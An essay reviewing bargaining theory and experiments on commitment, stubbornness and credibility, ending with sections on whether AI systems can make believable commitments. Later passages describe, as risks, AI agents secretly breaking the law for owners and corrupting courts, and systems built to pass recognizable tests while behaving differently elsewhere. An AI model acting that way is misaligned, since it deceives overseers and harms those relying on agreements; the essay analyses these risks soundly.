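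Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached this conclusion in 2008 with a model in which each side chooses its own demand. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, describe the small changes in assumptions that led to it. In 1953, Nash studied two players who must make demands at the same time. He added a little uncertainty about the size of the pie they were dividing and found a single outcome, in which none of it was wasted. In 2004, Werner Güth and colleagues let the players wait instead of making a demand, and found two outcomes, in each of which one player took almost everything. Ellingsen and Miettinen kept the option of waiting but let commitments fail, and found one outcome, in which both players try to commit to taking the whole pie. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, which builds on their paper, notes that such clashes may be unavoidable if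 the parties can commit only before negotiations begin.

Vincent Crawford had already modelled uncertain commitments in 1982. In his model, each side announces a demand, learns how much it would lose by backing down, and then chooses whether to do so. Talks break down when both sides find they would lose too much by backing down. In the demand game above, by contrast, chance alone decides whether a commitment holds, and everyone makes the same demand.

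This kind of breakdown depends on uncertainty about how much each side would lose by backing down. Chlaß and Miettinen point to work by Abhinay Muthoo in which both sides know these losses from the start. The two sides then reach an agreement without waste, and their commitments typically affect only who gets how much. A government that wants to use commitments safely therefore has a reason to let its rival see how much it would lose by backing down.

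How long commitments last also matters. In *Tough negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) consider commitments that lapse at random and that either side can then renew. The parties begin with incompatible demands and wait until one side's commitment lapses. The faster commitments lapse, the more equal the eventual terms. In this model, a long-lasting commitment helps a party hold out for a larger share, so hard bargainers would want theirs to last.

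### Pretending to be stubborn

A party may not need to bind itself if others suspect that it would never back down. In *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000), some bargainers are obstinate types, who insist on a fixed share and never accept less. The rest are flexible, but at first their rivals can't tell which type they face. A flexible party that reveals its type encourages its rival to hold out, so flexible parties imitate obstinate ones. If both sides do this, each waits for the other to give in.

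Suppose both sides demand 60 of the 100 units, and each values a benefit 5% less for every year it has to wait. A side that gives in now gets 40 units. Waiting a year reduces the value of those units by 5%, or 2 units, but if its rival gives in first, it gets 60, a gain of 20. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the rival has at least a 10% chance per year of giving in. If the chance were higher, nobody would give in yet, and if it were lower, everyone flexible would give in immediately, so in equilibrium each side gives in at a rate of 10% a year. In general, when both sides demand *d* and discount the future at a rate *r*, each gives in at the rate *r*(100 − *d*)/(2*d* − 100).

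Together the two sides concede at a rate of 20% a year, so they take about five years to agree, and the delay wastes 20% of the pie. Each expects 40 units, the same as it would have got by giving in at the start. If both demand 70 units instead, each concedes at a rate of 3.75% a year, and the delay wastes 40% of the pie.

The longer a party holds out, the more likely it is to be truly obstinate. Eventually its rival becomes certain of this and, if flexible, gives in. If 1% of bargainers are obstinate and both parties demand 60% of what they are dividing, reaching that certainty takes about 46 years.

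In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) use the example of a carpet worth $2,000 to the vendor and $12,000 to the buyer. The vendor asks for $10,000 and the buyer offers $4,000, so each is claiming $8,000 of a possible $10,000 gain. Each concedes at a third of its discount rate. Either could gain $2,000 by giving in at once, and neither can expect more from haggling, so their expected gains total $4,000 and delay wastes the other 60%.

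These figures assume that both sides make the same demand. Suppose instead that one side demands 55 and the other 60, and that each has a 1% chance of being obstinate. The lower demand makes giving in more attractive to the rival, who would get 45 instead of 40. To keep the rival willing to wait, the side demanding 55 has to concede at a higher rate than the rival does, 15% a year against about 13%. If it holds out anyway, the rival becomes convinced sooner that it is obstinate. Both sides can become certain about each other at the same time only if the side demanding 60 gives in immediately about 40% of the time. The side demanding 55 therefore expects 46 units, six more than if it had demanded 60.

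This advantage grows as obstinate bargainers become rarer. If only one in a million is obstinate, the greedier side gives in at once 78% of the time, and the side demanding 55 expects almost 52. Abreu and Gul show that delay and waste disappear as the chance of obstinacy approaches zero. In that limit, if bargainers can also imitate a wide range of obstinate types, their shares depend only on patience, and pretending to be obstinate gains neither side anything extra. A side that discounts the future at 5% a year would get two-thirds of the total against one that discounts it at 10%.

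It is thus an empirical question how many bargainers are obstinate and whether others believe such bargainers exist. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, an experiment named after the model, Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer (2015) had people make opening demands and then choose repeatedly whether to insist or give in. The experimenters planted obstinate types among the bargainers, and people imitated them, as the theory predicts.

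In *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types* (2022), Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen let bargainers change their offers as they went along. In their main experiment, pairs took turns proposing how to divide a pie that shrank by 10% each round. In some groups, people had a one-in-four chance of facing a robot that always insisted on 70%, and everyone knew this. In those groups, 45% of people's opening demands were for exactly 70%. In groups without robots, only 11% of opening demands were above two-thirds. Heggedal and colleagues estimate that between 10% and 13% of their subjects were stubborn by nature, and that roughly another third were imitating the robots.

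People seem to imitate stubborn types only when they share a belief about them. Some people in the groups without robots were naturally stubborn, but nobody knew how many there were or what they would insist on, and few others copied them. Willingness to imitate also varies. Malik, Mihm and colleagues found in *Gender differences in bargaining with asymmetric information* that men imitated inflexible types more often than women did, but only when the bargainers did not know each other's gender.

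### If the other side can't see it

Suppose that in the demand game, a flexible party that doesn't notice a commitment holds out for half, and the talks fail. Committing to 60 then beats staying flexible only if the rival is more than 83% likely to notice. For a demand of 90, a 56% chance is enough, so a larger demand can make up for a lower chance of being noticed.

Chlaß and Miettinen tested how much bargainers gain when the other side can see the least they will accept. They had 288 students in Jena divide €12 in pairs over 16 rounds, with a new partner each time. One student in each pair proposed a division, and the other, the responder, set the smallest share she would accept. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. In one version, the proposer could not see the responder's minimum. In another, the proposer saw it before making an offer, and the responder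 could not lower it.

Because the proposer can't do better than the remaining €2, a purely selfish responder whose minimum is visible should insist on €10, but none did. Commitments averaged about €6.40, and the most common was exactly half the money. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, call it a recurring puzzle that people in bargaining experiments use a strong position less than theory predicts.

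Even so, by the last round responders earned an estimated €5.90 when their minimum was visible, compared with €3.60 when it was hidden. Proposers earned between €5.70 and €5.90 either way, so the gain did not come at their expense. Pairs reached agreement about 21 percentage points more often when the minimum was visible, and each extra agreement gave them another €10 to share. In this experiment, an open commitment seems to have worked mainly by letting proposers see what responders would accept.

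Ordinary fairness doesn't fully explain the responders' restraint, because proposers in the hidden version held an equally strong position and demanded much more. Chlaß and Miettinen think responders may have left proposers some room to choose, and that proposers rewarded them for it.

Rivals must also believe that an actor would lose a lot by breaking a visible commitment. In a hypothetical case, a responder announces that she will accept no less than 60 of 100 units and will forfeit 30 if she backs down. She would still gain 10 by accepting an offer of 40, so the announcement protects her only against offers below 30. *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility* (Chen, Wang and Zong, 2023) reports an experiment in which responders chose both the minimum and the penalty. Fewer than 40% chose a penalty large enough to make their commitment fully credible, and many left themselves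 a way out even when it cost them money. Proposers were more likely to raise their offers when the commitment was fully credible.

Committing through a representative can also help a bargainer. Chlaß and Miettinen describe a 2001 experiment by Chaim Fershtman and Uri Gneezy in which either side could gain by sending a delegate whose incentives the other side could see. This resembles Schelling's example of negotiators whose position a legislature has fixed.

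A party might also protect itself by refusing to keep track of its rival's stubbornness. Schlegel and Sun imagine a carpet buyer who takes a pill that makes him forget how long he has been haggling. The vendor can't wear him down, because he never becomes more convinced that the vendor is obstinate. They construct an equilibrium in which the vendor sees him take the pill and gives in. However, they assume that only the buyer has the pill, and he wins because forgetting makes him the inflexible one.

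### If both sides can commit

In the demand game, both sides lose by being able to commit. Chlaß and Miettinen found no such loss in a third version of their experiment, in which the proposer and the responder committed at the same time, each without seeing the other's choice. Proposers committed even though, in theory, they had no reason to, since they could wait to see what the responder insisted on and then claim the rest. By the end, almost everyone in both roles was committing to €5 or €6, and commitments almost never clashed. Pairs reached agreement about 26 percentage points more often than in the version with hidden minimums.

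The demand game doesn't rule this out, because two parties that both commit to half never clash. But this works only if they have the same idea of half. The students could have divided the €12 equally, at €6 each, or divided their gains from agreeing equally, which would have given the proposer €7 and the responder €5. Kokotajlo's two AI systems went to war over a difference of this kind. The students settled on €6 each, but they had 16 rounds of practice and little money at stake in each. Two governments that meet once and disagree about what they are dividing might have more trouble.

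It is also unclear how much the risk of a clash restrains people. In Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment, responders committed to about 34 cents less when proposers could commit too, and made fewer ambitious demands. Chen and colleagues told some responders the smallest share the proposer would accept, but according to Chlaß and Miettinen, this did not change how responders committed.

More parties make agreement harder if each has a veto. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, a theoretical study, models parties who can declare before each vote that they will reject any proposal that gives them less than a certain amount. Under unanimity, an inefficient equilibrium always exists, and an efficient one exists only if there are few enough parties and their declarations are reliable enough. Under any form of majority rule, every equilibrium is efficient. A party that insists on too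 much may be left out, because a majority can pass a proposal without its vote.

### If the other side can walk away

Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel showed in 2002 that the option to leave can remove the incentive to imitate obstinate types. If walking away is worth more than an obstinate party offers, nobody will accept that offer, so pretending to be obstinate gains nothing.

Heggedal and colleagues tested this by letting some bargainers end the talks, which gave each side a third of the pie, slightly more than the 30% that the robots offered. In groups with robots, the share of opening demands for exactly 70% fell from 45% to 13%.

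The bargainers were no better off overall, though. When neither player was a robot, the responder walked away immediately in 18% of games, wasting a third of the pie each time. Some people left even when offered more than they would get by leaving, which Heggedal and colleagues attribute to a dislike of unfair offers. The option to leave made aggressive demands less rewarding, but people used it so often that the waste cancelled out the gains from less imitation.

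Adding a similar option to the demand game creates another problem, because it can make clashes more common. Suppose each party can walk away with 30 units. A commitment to 90 is now useless, because a flexible rival would rather leave than accept 10, and the committer gets 30 instead of the 50 it could have had. But a flexible rival would still accept 40, so a commitment to 60 can still work. It is also less risky than before, because two parties that both commit to 60 now get 30 each instead of nothing. In the stable mixture, each party commits half the time instead of a fifth of the time. The chance of a clash rises from 4% to 25%, and each party's average payoff falls from 48 to 45.

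In Heggedal and colleagues' groups with robots, adding the option to leave raised the share of opening demands that fell between half and two-thirds of the pie from 21% to 42%. This fits the demand game, although many of the people who made those demands would presumably have asked for 70% if their partners had been unable to leave.

Walking away also protects only a party that has an acceptable alternative to a deal. The cautious power in Moorhouse's example had only a gamble as its alternative, which left it open to a bolder rival's demands. The target of a threat is usually even worse off, because it cannot escape the threatened harm by breaking off the talks.

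## Does competition favour actors with stubborn values?

The bargainers in the demand game choose whether to commit, but some actors have no need to, because their values already rule out accepting less than they demand. A government that regards a whole territory as sacred, for example, would rather fight than give up part of it, so it doesn't have to bind itself before talks about dividing the territory.

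An actor may later regret a binding commitment and look for a way out, but one with stubborn values has nothing to regret. If such actors do better than others, they could end up holding much of the world's power even though no actor decided to bind itself.

Economists study this possibility with the "indirect evolutionary approach", which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992. In these models, actors choose according to their preferences, their choices lead to material payoffs such as money or territory, and those payoffs determine which preferences spread. Preferences may spread because successful actors have more offspring, because successful firms expand, or because people copy whoever is doing well.

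The demand game can be reinterpreted this way by treating the chance that each side commits as the stubborn share of a population. Actors who can't bear to take less than 60 of 100 units would then spread until they made up 20% of the population. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) cites a similar 1997 finding by Tore Ellingsen that preferences for aggressive bargaining can survive when two sides make demands at the same time.

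### A taste for size

In some contests, a preference for a large share that rivals can see can completely displace other preferences. In an invented example, two companies make the same product at no cost, and its price in dollars is 120 minus the total number of units they make. If both owners care only about profit, each company makes 40 units, sells them for $40 apiece and earns $1,600.

Now suppose one owner likes running a big company, so she values each unit she sells at $30 more than its price. Her rival knows this and expects her to produce more, so he cuts back to 30 units while she makes 60. The price falls to $30, and she earns $1,800 to his $900. She earns more than she would if she cared only about profit.

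If her rival has the same taste, each makes 50 units and earns $1,000, which is more than the $900 he would earn by caring only about profit. The taste therefore raises an owner's profit whatever the other owner is like, so it would spread through a population of owners and leave them all poorer than before.

*The dynamic evolution of preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) explains why such results are common. A bias affects an actor's payoff directly, by changing the actor's own choices, and indirectly, by changing the choices of others who respond to it. A small bias moves the actor only slightly away from its best choice, so the direct loss is tiny, but the indirect gain may be much larger. If the owner in the example valued each unit at only $1 more than its price, she would lose 25 cents if her rival did not react, but she gains about $13 because he does.

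A companion paper, *What to maximize if you must* (2007), shows that some degree of bias is beneficial in almost every game, for almost every kind of bias, so competition that rewards higher payoffs will not eliminate it. The paper also works out how much bias a population would end up with. In the example, owners would come to value each unit at $24 more than its price, and each company would earn $1,152, or 28% less than if no owner had this bias.

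However, the bias that helps an actor may be a generous one. Greed helps the owner because her rival responds by producing less. If the companies set prices instead, a rival who expected her to keep her price high would raise his own, so she could gain from being known to dislike undercutting people. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) describes other cases in which an actor loses something directly by caring about others but gains more from how they respond.

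To predict where a population will settle, Heifetz and his co-authors also assume that each pair of dispositions leads to only one stable outcome. Chicken and the demand game have several, so the prediction doesn't directly apply to them.

### If rivals can't see the preference

The rival in the example cuts back only because he knows what the other owner wants. If he thought she cared only about profit, he would make 40 units and she would make 55. The price would fall to $25, and her taste would cost her $225.

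The advantage of an unusual preference therefore depends on others seeing it. Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, found that when nobody can observe others' preferences, self-interest is stable in a large set of environments. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) found that when preferences are hidden, a population can be stable only if nobody could earn more by acting differently.

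Tough bargaining can still survive under that condition. If most people settle for 40 units, a purely self-interested bargainer will demand 60, just as a stubborn one would, so the stubborn bargainer's values give her no advantage.

Rivals don't need to see a preference every time for competition to favour it. Heifetz and colleagues also consider actors who can observe each other's preferences in only some of their meetings. The table applies this case to the two companies.

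| Meetings in which owners know each other's tastes | Extra value they come to place on each unit | Profit of each company |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1,600 |
| 10% | $2.60 | $1,563 |
| 50% | $12.60 | $1,396 |
| All | $24 | $1,152 |

An actor can do better by convincingly faking stubbornness than by being stubborn. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* points out that results which rely on visible preferences are vulnerable to mimics, who show the signs of a preference without having it. In the demand game, a mimic could get 60 units from a flexible partner and settle for 40 with a truly stubborn one, whereas two stubborn actors who met would get nothing. But as mimics become more common, others have less reason to give way to signs of stubbornness. An AI system could avoid this problem if rivals could verify its values.

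Hidden biases may sometimes survive too. The same paper cites work by Frenkel, Heller and Teper in which several biases persist together because each roughly offsets the errors the others cause.

### Anger and guilt

People can already see some of each other's preferences. In the 1980s, the economists Robert Frank and Jack Hirshleifer argued that emotions can make threats and promises credible. Hirshleifer made this argument in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*.

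Suppose a thief can take $20 from a shopkeeper, and chasing him would cost her $30. If she cares only about money, she will let him go, so he steals. But if she gets furious and chases thieves whatever it costs, and he can tell, he leaves her alone and she never has to spend the $30. Guilt can make promises believable in the same way. The kidnapper in Schelling's example could have released his prisoner if he had known that the prisoner would feel too guilty to break a promise not to inform on him.

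*The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) treats smiles and scowls as credible messages and describes how psychologists have begun to test the theory in experiments. *Credible Threats* (2025) proposes that spoken threats work through beliefs and emotions, and predicts that they can have large effects even where standard models predict none.

Anger also has an advantage over general stubbornness, because it depends on what the other side does. Two quick-tempered shopkeepers can trade peacefully as long as neither steals, whereas two actors who both insist on 60% of the gains can't make a deal.

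People can fake emotions. *Emotions*, a set of course notes on behavioural economics, cites Richard Nixon's "Madman Theory". Nixon mimicked a madman so that the North Vietnamese would believe he might do anything to end the war.

### Sending someone tougher

An actor without stubborn values can hire someone who has them. Economists call this strategic delegation, and Heifetz and his co-authors trace it to research that includes 1987 work by Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd.

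In the two-company example, an owner who cares only about profit could hire a manager and pay him a bonus for every unit sold. If the bonus makes him act as though each unit were worth $30 more than its price, and the rival knows about it, the company earns $1,800 before his pay. The owner can lower his salary to offset the bonus. But the rival can hire such a manager too. If both owners choose the bonus that serves them best, they settle on $24 per unit and earn $1,152 each, the same as owners who actually valued size.

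Deploying an AI system with fixed demands would be similar. The people who deploy it need not become more stubborn themselves, and they can still reconsider what to do with whatever it wins. Delegation therefore threatens later reflection less than a population of stubborn rulers would. It could also spread much faster, because a company or government could copy the instructions of the most successful system without waiting for stubborn actors to grow and displace others.

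Delegation works only if the rival believes the owner won't overrule the delegate, so an owner who wants the full benefit must give up the power to intervene. An owner who delegates to a manager gives up that power only until the manager's contract ends, but an AI system could keep pressing the same demands long after the people who chose them had died.

### How many stubborn actors can persist?

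In the demand game, stubborn actors do worse as they become more common, because they meet each other more often and get nothing when they do. How many can persist depends on what they demand, whom they meet and what else they lose by being stubborn. The table shows the largest share of the population they could maintain under different invented assumptions.

| | Stubborn actors insist on 60 | Stubborn actors insist on 90 |
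|---|---|---|
| Everyone meets at random | 20% | 80% |
| Each actor meets its own kind in 10% of meetings, and others at random | 9% | 69% |
| Each actor meets its own kind in 20% of meetings, and others at random | None | 55% |
| Everyone meets at random, but stubbornness costs 5 units elsewhere | 10% | 70% |

Even a small tendency for actors to meet their own kind can eliminate the more modest stubborn actors. Alger and Weibull (2013) show in *Homo Moralis* how this tendency can favour a different preference, even when preferences are hidden. In their model, the stable preference mixes self-interest with a moral concern to do what would be best if everyone did the same. Someone with enough of that concern would not insist on 60, because if everyone insisted on 60, nobody would get anything.

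The last row of the table matters because actors deal with each other in many ways, and a preference that helps in one kind of interaction may hurt in another. For example, an actor gains nothing overall if refusing to compromise wins it 10 extra units in territorial disputes but loses it 10 units of trade. *Smart Transformations* (2015) therefore examines which distortions of payoffs succeed on average across a class of games.

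In the table, greedier actors can persist in greater numbers, but only if nobody can avoid them. Suppose a flexible actor can turn a partner away and look for another, but loses 9 units with each search. As long as nearly everyone is flexible, it can expect about 41 units from looking again, so it will refuse to deal with a stubborn actor who would leave it 40. Once stubborn actors exceed 10% of the population, finding a flexible partner takes too long on average, and giving in becomes the better choice. Stubborn actors can then grow to 20%, though they could not have spread from near zero.

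Actors who insist on 90 units do much worse under the same rule. They leave their partners only 10, so flexible actors refuse them until these stubborn actors make up more than 77% of the population. The ability to choose partners therefore protects best against extreme demands. It protects much less when there are only two or three great powers and none of them can find other partners.

Self-interest doesn't necessarily win when actors can choose their partners, either. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) finds that selfish actors are hard to exploit but may get stuck in wasteful dealings with each other. Actors who care about the total payoff avoid that waste, but they can also fail to win.

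Stubborn actors could also lose to a more selective kind of hardliner. Newcomers might demand 60 from everyone else but split evenly with each other. They would do as well as ordinary stubborn actors against outsiders and get 50 instead of nothing when they met their own kind, so they would gradually replace the ordinary stubborn actors. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya showed that when preferences are visible and any preference can arise, a population can be stable only if it wastes none of the available payoff. The owners who like size would be similarly vulnerable to newcomers who fought them for the market but held back against each other.

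### Fanaticism as a bargaining asset

Fanatics are probably the closest real-world equivalent to the stubborn actors in these models. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on how they might influence the far future, defines them by absolute certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil, and a willingness to use any means. It argues mainly from history and does not model bargaining.

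The essay agrees that fanaticism can be an asset in bargaining, because a hateful fanatic's threat to start a world war is easier to believe than a friendly prime minister's. But fanatics' promises are harder to believe than their threats, since everyone knows that they regard outsiders as evil. Finland fought the Soviet Union in 1939 partly because it couldn't trust Stalin to stop at the territory he was asking for. Stalin was himself on the receiving end of a broken promise in 1941, when Germany violated its non-aggression pact with the Soviet Union and invaded. Fanatics may therefore gain more from threats but also fight more wars that a trusted promise would have prevented.

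Fanatical regimes also struggle to keep allies because they are intolerant, and to learn because they are dogmatic. Nazi Germany drove out many of its best scientists, and its nuclear programme failed partly because the regime rejected "Jewish physics". Yet fanatical regimes have sometimes allowed practical thinking in the areas that mattered most for power, or stolen technology from more open societies. The Soviet Union built nuclear weapons and remained a superpower for decades.

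The essay counts three authoritarian states as clearly governed by fanatical ideologies today: Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan. Together they have about 2% of the world's people and 0.5% of its output. We can't infer from these figures what share stubborn actors would end up with, because the figures reflect wars, coups and geography as well as bargaining. But North Korea shows that a stubborn actor can last without prospering. Its economy is worth about $30 billion and South Koreans are more than 20 times richer, but the state has survived since 1948, partly because it could do terrible damage to anyone who tried to intervene.

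The essay suggests that fanatics might permanently control a small part of a much larger civilization if defence stays easier than attack. According to the essay, they would probably reject further reflection and try to lock in their values, and learning more probably wouldn't change their minds.

An actor can succeed in bargaining without that kind of certainty. A comment on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* contrasts fanatics with "pure conquerors", who want power but would in principle be open to reflection, trade and compromise. In the demand game, a conqueror who insists on 60 units earns as much as a fanatic who does the same, so competition over shares gives fanatics no advantage. The fanatic gains one only if rivals hold out longer against the conqueror because they hope to change his mind.

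Even a minority of fanatics could prevent later revision if everyone had to agree to it, as in the earlier example of ten countries whose pledges depended on each other.

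## Can AI make a commitment that rivals believe?

An actor gains little by binding itself, or by having stubborn values, unless its rivals can tell. Kokotajlo expects rivals to believe an AI's commitments but doesn't explain how they would check them.

In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä reviews the ways AI might make commitments that rivals believe. She looks for a method that suits many kinds of promise, doesn't depend on a particular AI design, and takes fewer resources than the deals it makes possible are worth. Every method she considers has potentially serious drawbacks.

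### Programs that read each other's code

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described games in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program reads the other's code and then acts. The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, work through the idea with this Prisoner's Dilemma.

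| | Second player cooperates | Second player betrays |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **First player betrays** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

In the ordinary game, both players betray and get 0. Now suppose each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise betrays. The two programs cooperate, and each player gets 2. A player who switched to any other program would be betrayed and get at most 0, so neither has a reason to switch. However, two programs that always betray are also an equilibrium.

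Checking for identical text is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two programs that do this will betray each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. A sturdier program searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and betrays if it finds none within a set length. Two copies of this program will cooperate if they search far enough, even though each must first prove that the other will. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. Here, the system can prove that a proof of mutual cooperation would make both programs cooperate, so such a proof exists.

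No other program can exploit this one, but it can exploit a more trusting program. Duclaux and colleagues matched it against a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will betray it. Swapping cooperation and betrayal turns each program into the other, so they must act in opposite ways. Since the first program can't be exploited, it must be the one that betrays, and the trusting one gets −1.

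Requiring proof also has a drawback, because a program may fail to identify a partner that would cooperate. Suppose the partner cooperates only because its own search has found nothing. To prove that the partner will cooperate, the program has to prove that this search finds nothing, and nobody knows whether such a proof would always fit within the limit.

Programs can also predict each other by simulation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, consider this more practical than searching for proofs. A program that relies on simulation also responds the same way to any two programs that behave alike. But two programs that naively simulate each other may never finish, and without a shared source of randomness, simulation can't support every deal that Tennenholtz's method can.

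Aggressive commitments also become credible when programs can read each other's code. In Chicken, a player could submit a program that always goes straight. A rival program that reads it and picks the best reply will swerve. The same transparency that lets two players cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma would therefore help an actor win a commitment race.

### What an inspection misses

In Tennenholtz's game, the code each player reads is the code that runs, and nothing else can act. In real life, an owner could replace a system after the inspection or keep another one elsewhere. Leskelä raises a similar problem with an AI that redesigns itself so that others can understand it. A rival could inspect its whole structure and still not know whether it had secretly changed something in its surroundings beforehand.

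Better inspection of the declared system doesn't close this gap. In an invented example, a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival's declared system would break a promise, and separately a 20% chance that the rival has a hidden system that would. It therefore gives the promise a 56% chance of holding. A perfect inspection that clears the declared system raises this to 80%. To raise it further, the government would have to search the rest of the rival's country for hidden systems.

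Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the other observes, the stable outcomes are exactly those of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means both players betray. Testing a system has the same weakness if the tests are recognizable, because an owner could build a system that behaves well on every test and differently everywhere else.

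Inspection can still work without being perfect. With the payoffs in the table, a side that cheats gets 3 if the other side misses the change and 0 if it notices, compared with 2 for cooperating. Cheating is therefore worse on average than cooperating once the chance of detection exceeds one in three. In simulations with eight programs, Duclaux and colleagues found that more information about the other program led to more cooperation, except in some narrow ranges where there was little information to begin with. But the gain from cheating would be much larger under an agreement that stops either side from taking over the world. If undetected cheating were worth 200 instead of 3, inspectors would have to catch more than 99% of attempts.

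### Why neural networks are hard to read

Leskelä points out that progress in AI has come mostly from training large systems whose workings are messy and opaque, not from the compact, elegant designs that people in AI safety used to expect. A similarly intelligent system might have been able to read such a design, but a rival could copy every number in a neural network without learning what the network would do in a crisis. Biologists have mapped all 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, and after years of work they still mostly can't explain its behaviour.

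AI systems may be worse at judging each other's honesty than people are. People share an evolutionary history and are adapted to living together, while two AI systems trained by different methods may have little in common.

Leskelä also considers the more hopeful possibility that transparent systems could make more profitable deals, which would give AI systems a reason to redesign themselves to be easier for others to understand. The first very capable systems would then be poor at making commitments, but their successors would be much better. That would delay Kokotajlo's race, but believable commitments might come too late for Moorhouse's deals.

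Another option is to train a simpler agent for one negotiation and let the rival watch the training. But someone would still have to carry out the deal, and Leskelä expects this to require a more capable system, which would be as hard to check as the original.

### An arbitrator that both sides build

If AI systems can't read each other, a much more powerful system might be able to read them all. Leskelä imagines several rivals jointly building such a system as an arbitrator, which would judge whether commitments were sincere but not punish anyone. That limited role might make it acceptable to actors who would never agree on a set of laws. The rivals would all watch its construction, so they could be fairly confident that none of them had secretly biased it.

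The arbitrator would need far more computing power than any of the systems it judged, and that power would have to grow as they improved. Nobody knows how large the advantage would have to be. People have billions more neurons than a salamander but can't predict what it will do next by looking at its brain. Leskelä expects that an arbitrator would have to rely partly on a system's origins and history and on small inconsistencies in its behaviour, in the hope that the system wasn't clever enough to hide them all.

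The builders would also face the original problem on a smaller scale. Each would need to be able to spot a flaw that another had planted in the arbitrator, even though none could read the others' systems well enough to do without an arbitrator.

Leskelä worries most about the arbitrator's cost. Suppose, for illustration, that each pair of ten AI systems could make one deal worth 4 units. The 45 deals would be worth 180 in total, so an arbitrator that costs 100 a year would be worth paying for. Once the systems have made 30 of the deals, the other 15 are worth only 60, and the systems will stop paying. Leskelä suggests that this may not matter, because by then the systems might have settled into cooperating. That seems right for a single exchange of goods. But a promise not to attack has to be believable for as long as an attack is tempting, so the arbitrator would have to keep checking it.

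### Networks of partial trust

Rivals might also rely on go-betweens. In Leskelä's example, system A trusts system B because they share many components, and B trusts system C because they have dealt with each other before. A and C can't judge each other directly, but they can make a deal through B. Using a go-between would be cheaper than building an arbitrator, and B could charge for the service.

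Trust weakens as it passes along a chain. If each link is 90% reliable, a chain of two is 81% reliable and a chain of five is 59%. Several go-betweens can make up for this if their mistakes are independent. If three of them each have a 19% chance of wrongly vouching for a dishonest system, all three will do so less than 1% of the time. But if A trusts all three because they are built from the same components as A, a trick that fools one will probably fool the rest.

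Go-betweens can also be bribed, like the third party in Schelling's house sale. And two great powers may not find anyone they both trust who can also judge their best systems. Leskelä calls the step from her sketch to a plausible real-world case shaky. The available links would depend mostly on how the AI systems came about, though she thinks developers might be able to create more on purpose.

### AI agents that would break the law

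States and companies act through agents, so nobody can rely on their promises unless those agents will carry them out. The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe argues that this makes it harder to agree now on what will happen after advanced AI arrives, because by then the agents may be AI systems willing to break the law for their owners.

In his example, two AI developers consider splitting their future profits if both take certain safety measures instead of racing. The first developer worries that the second will build an AI agent to enrich its shareholders. That agent could set up another agent to earn money secretly and post cheques directly to the shareholders. The money would never pass through the company, so the first developer would struggle to claim its share even if it found out. The AI agent might also corrupt any court that heard the case. Given these risks, the first developer probably won't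 make the deal.

As a remedy, O'Keefe proposes that both companies use only AI agents that obey the law, and let a neutral inspector, sworn to secrecy, check how the agents are built. Neither company could use AI in a legal dispute unless the other had equal access to it. He thinks the result would be much better than an agreement between owners of lawless agents, though not foolproof.

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article on international law, extends this idea to states. A treaty-following agent would carry out its government's instructions unless they required it to violate a particular treaty. For example, two countries might agree not to use AI agents against each other's critical infrastructure. Each would then deploy agents that refused orders to break that agreement.

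According to the article, this might help with three obstacles to treaties on AI. Governments dislike inspections that reveal how they use their systems. A country that promises to share the benefits of AI may stop sharing once it is far ahead. AI agents may also be very good at finding loopholes. If the agents themselves kept to the treaty, inspectors could in principle check how the agents were built instead of monitoring every order given to them.

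But the proposal only works if developers can build such agents and prove that they have. It mainly concerns agents that states deploy, so it leaves out companies like those in O'Keefe's example. A government could still give the forbidden order to a person, or to an undeclared system without the treaty built in. Two honest agents might also read the same clause differently, as Kokotajlo's two AI systems did with bullying. The article suggests that the agents could follow existing international rules for interpreting treaties, or that countries could set up a special tribunal.

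### A treaty enforced by both armies

A treaty-following agent only refuses to take part in a breach. MacAskill imagines putting AI enforcers in charge of both countries' soldiers and police. These enforcers would also stop others from breaching the treaty, so if a president ordered a surprise attack, the army wouldn't carry it out.

Hidden weapons would be less useful if most of a country's forces enforced the treaty. If 95% did, a president who had secretly kept control of the other 5% might have to defeat the 95% before attacking anyone else. The protection would fail if the hidden forces could win on their own, as they might with a new biological weapon.

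The two countries could also avoid some of the difficulty of reading neural networks by training one system together and each running an identical copy. Comparing two files is easy even if nobody understands their contents. Tennenholtz's fragile program uses the same test, but the fragility does no harm here because both sides want the files to match exactly. Each country would still need to be sure that the other had not planted a flaw during training.

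Identical copies can also behave differently if they receive different information. A government that controls what its copy sees could get it to attack by showing it false evidence that the other country had already broken the treaty. To prevent this, each country would have to inspect the other's sensors and communications as well as its AI.

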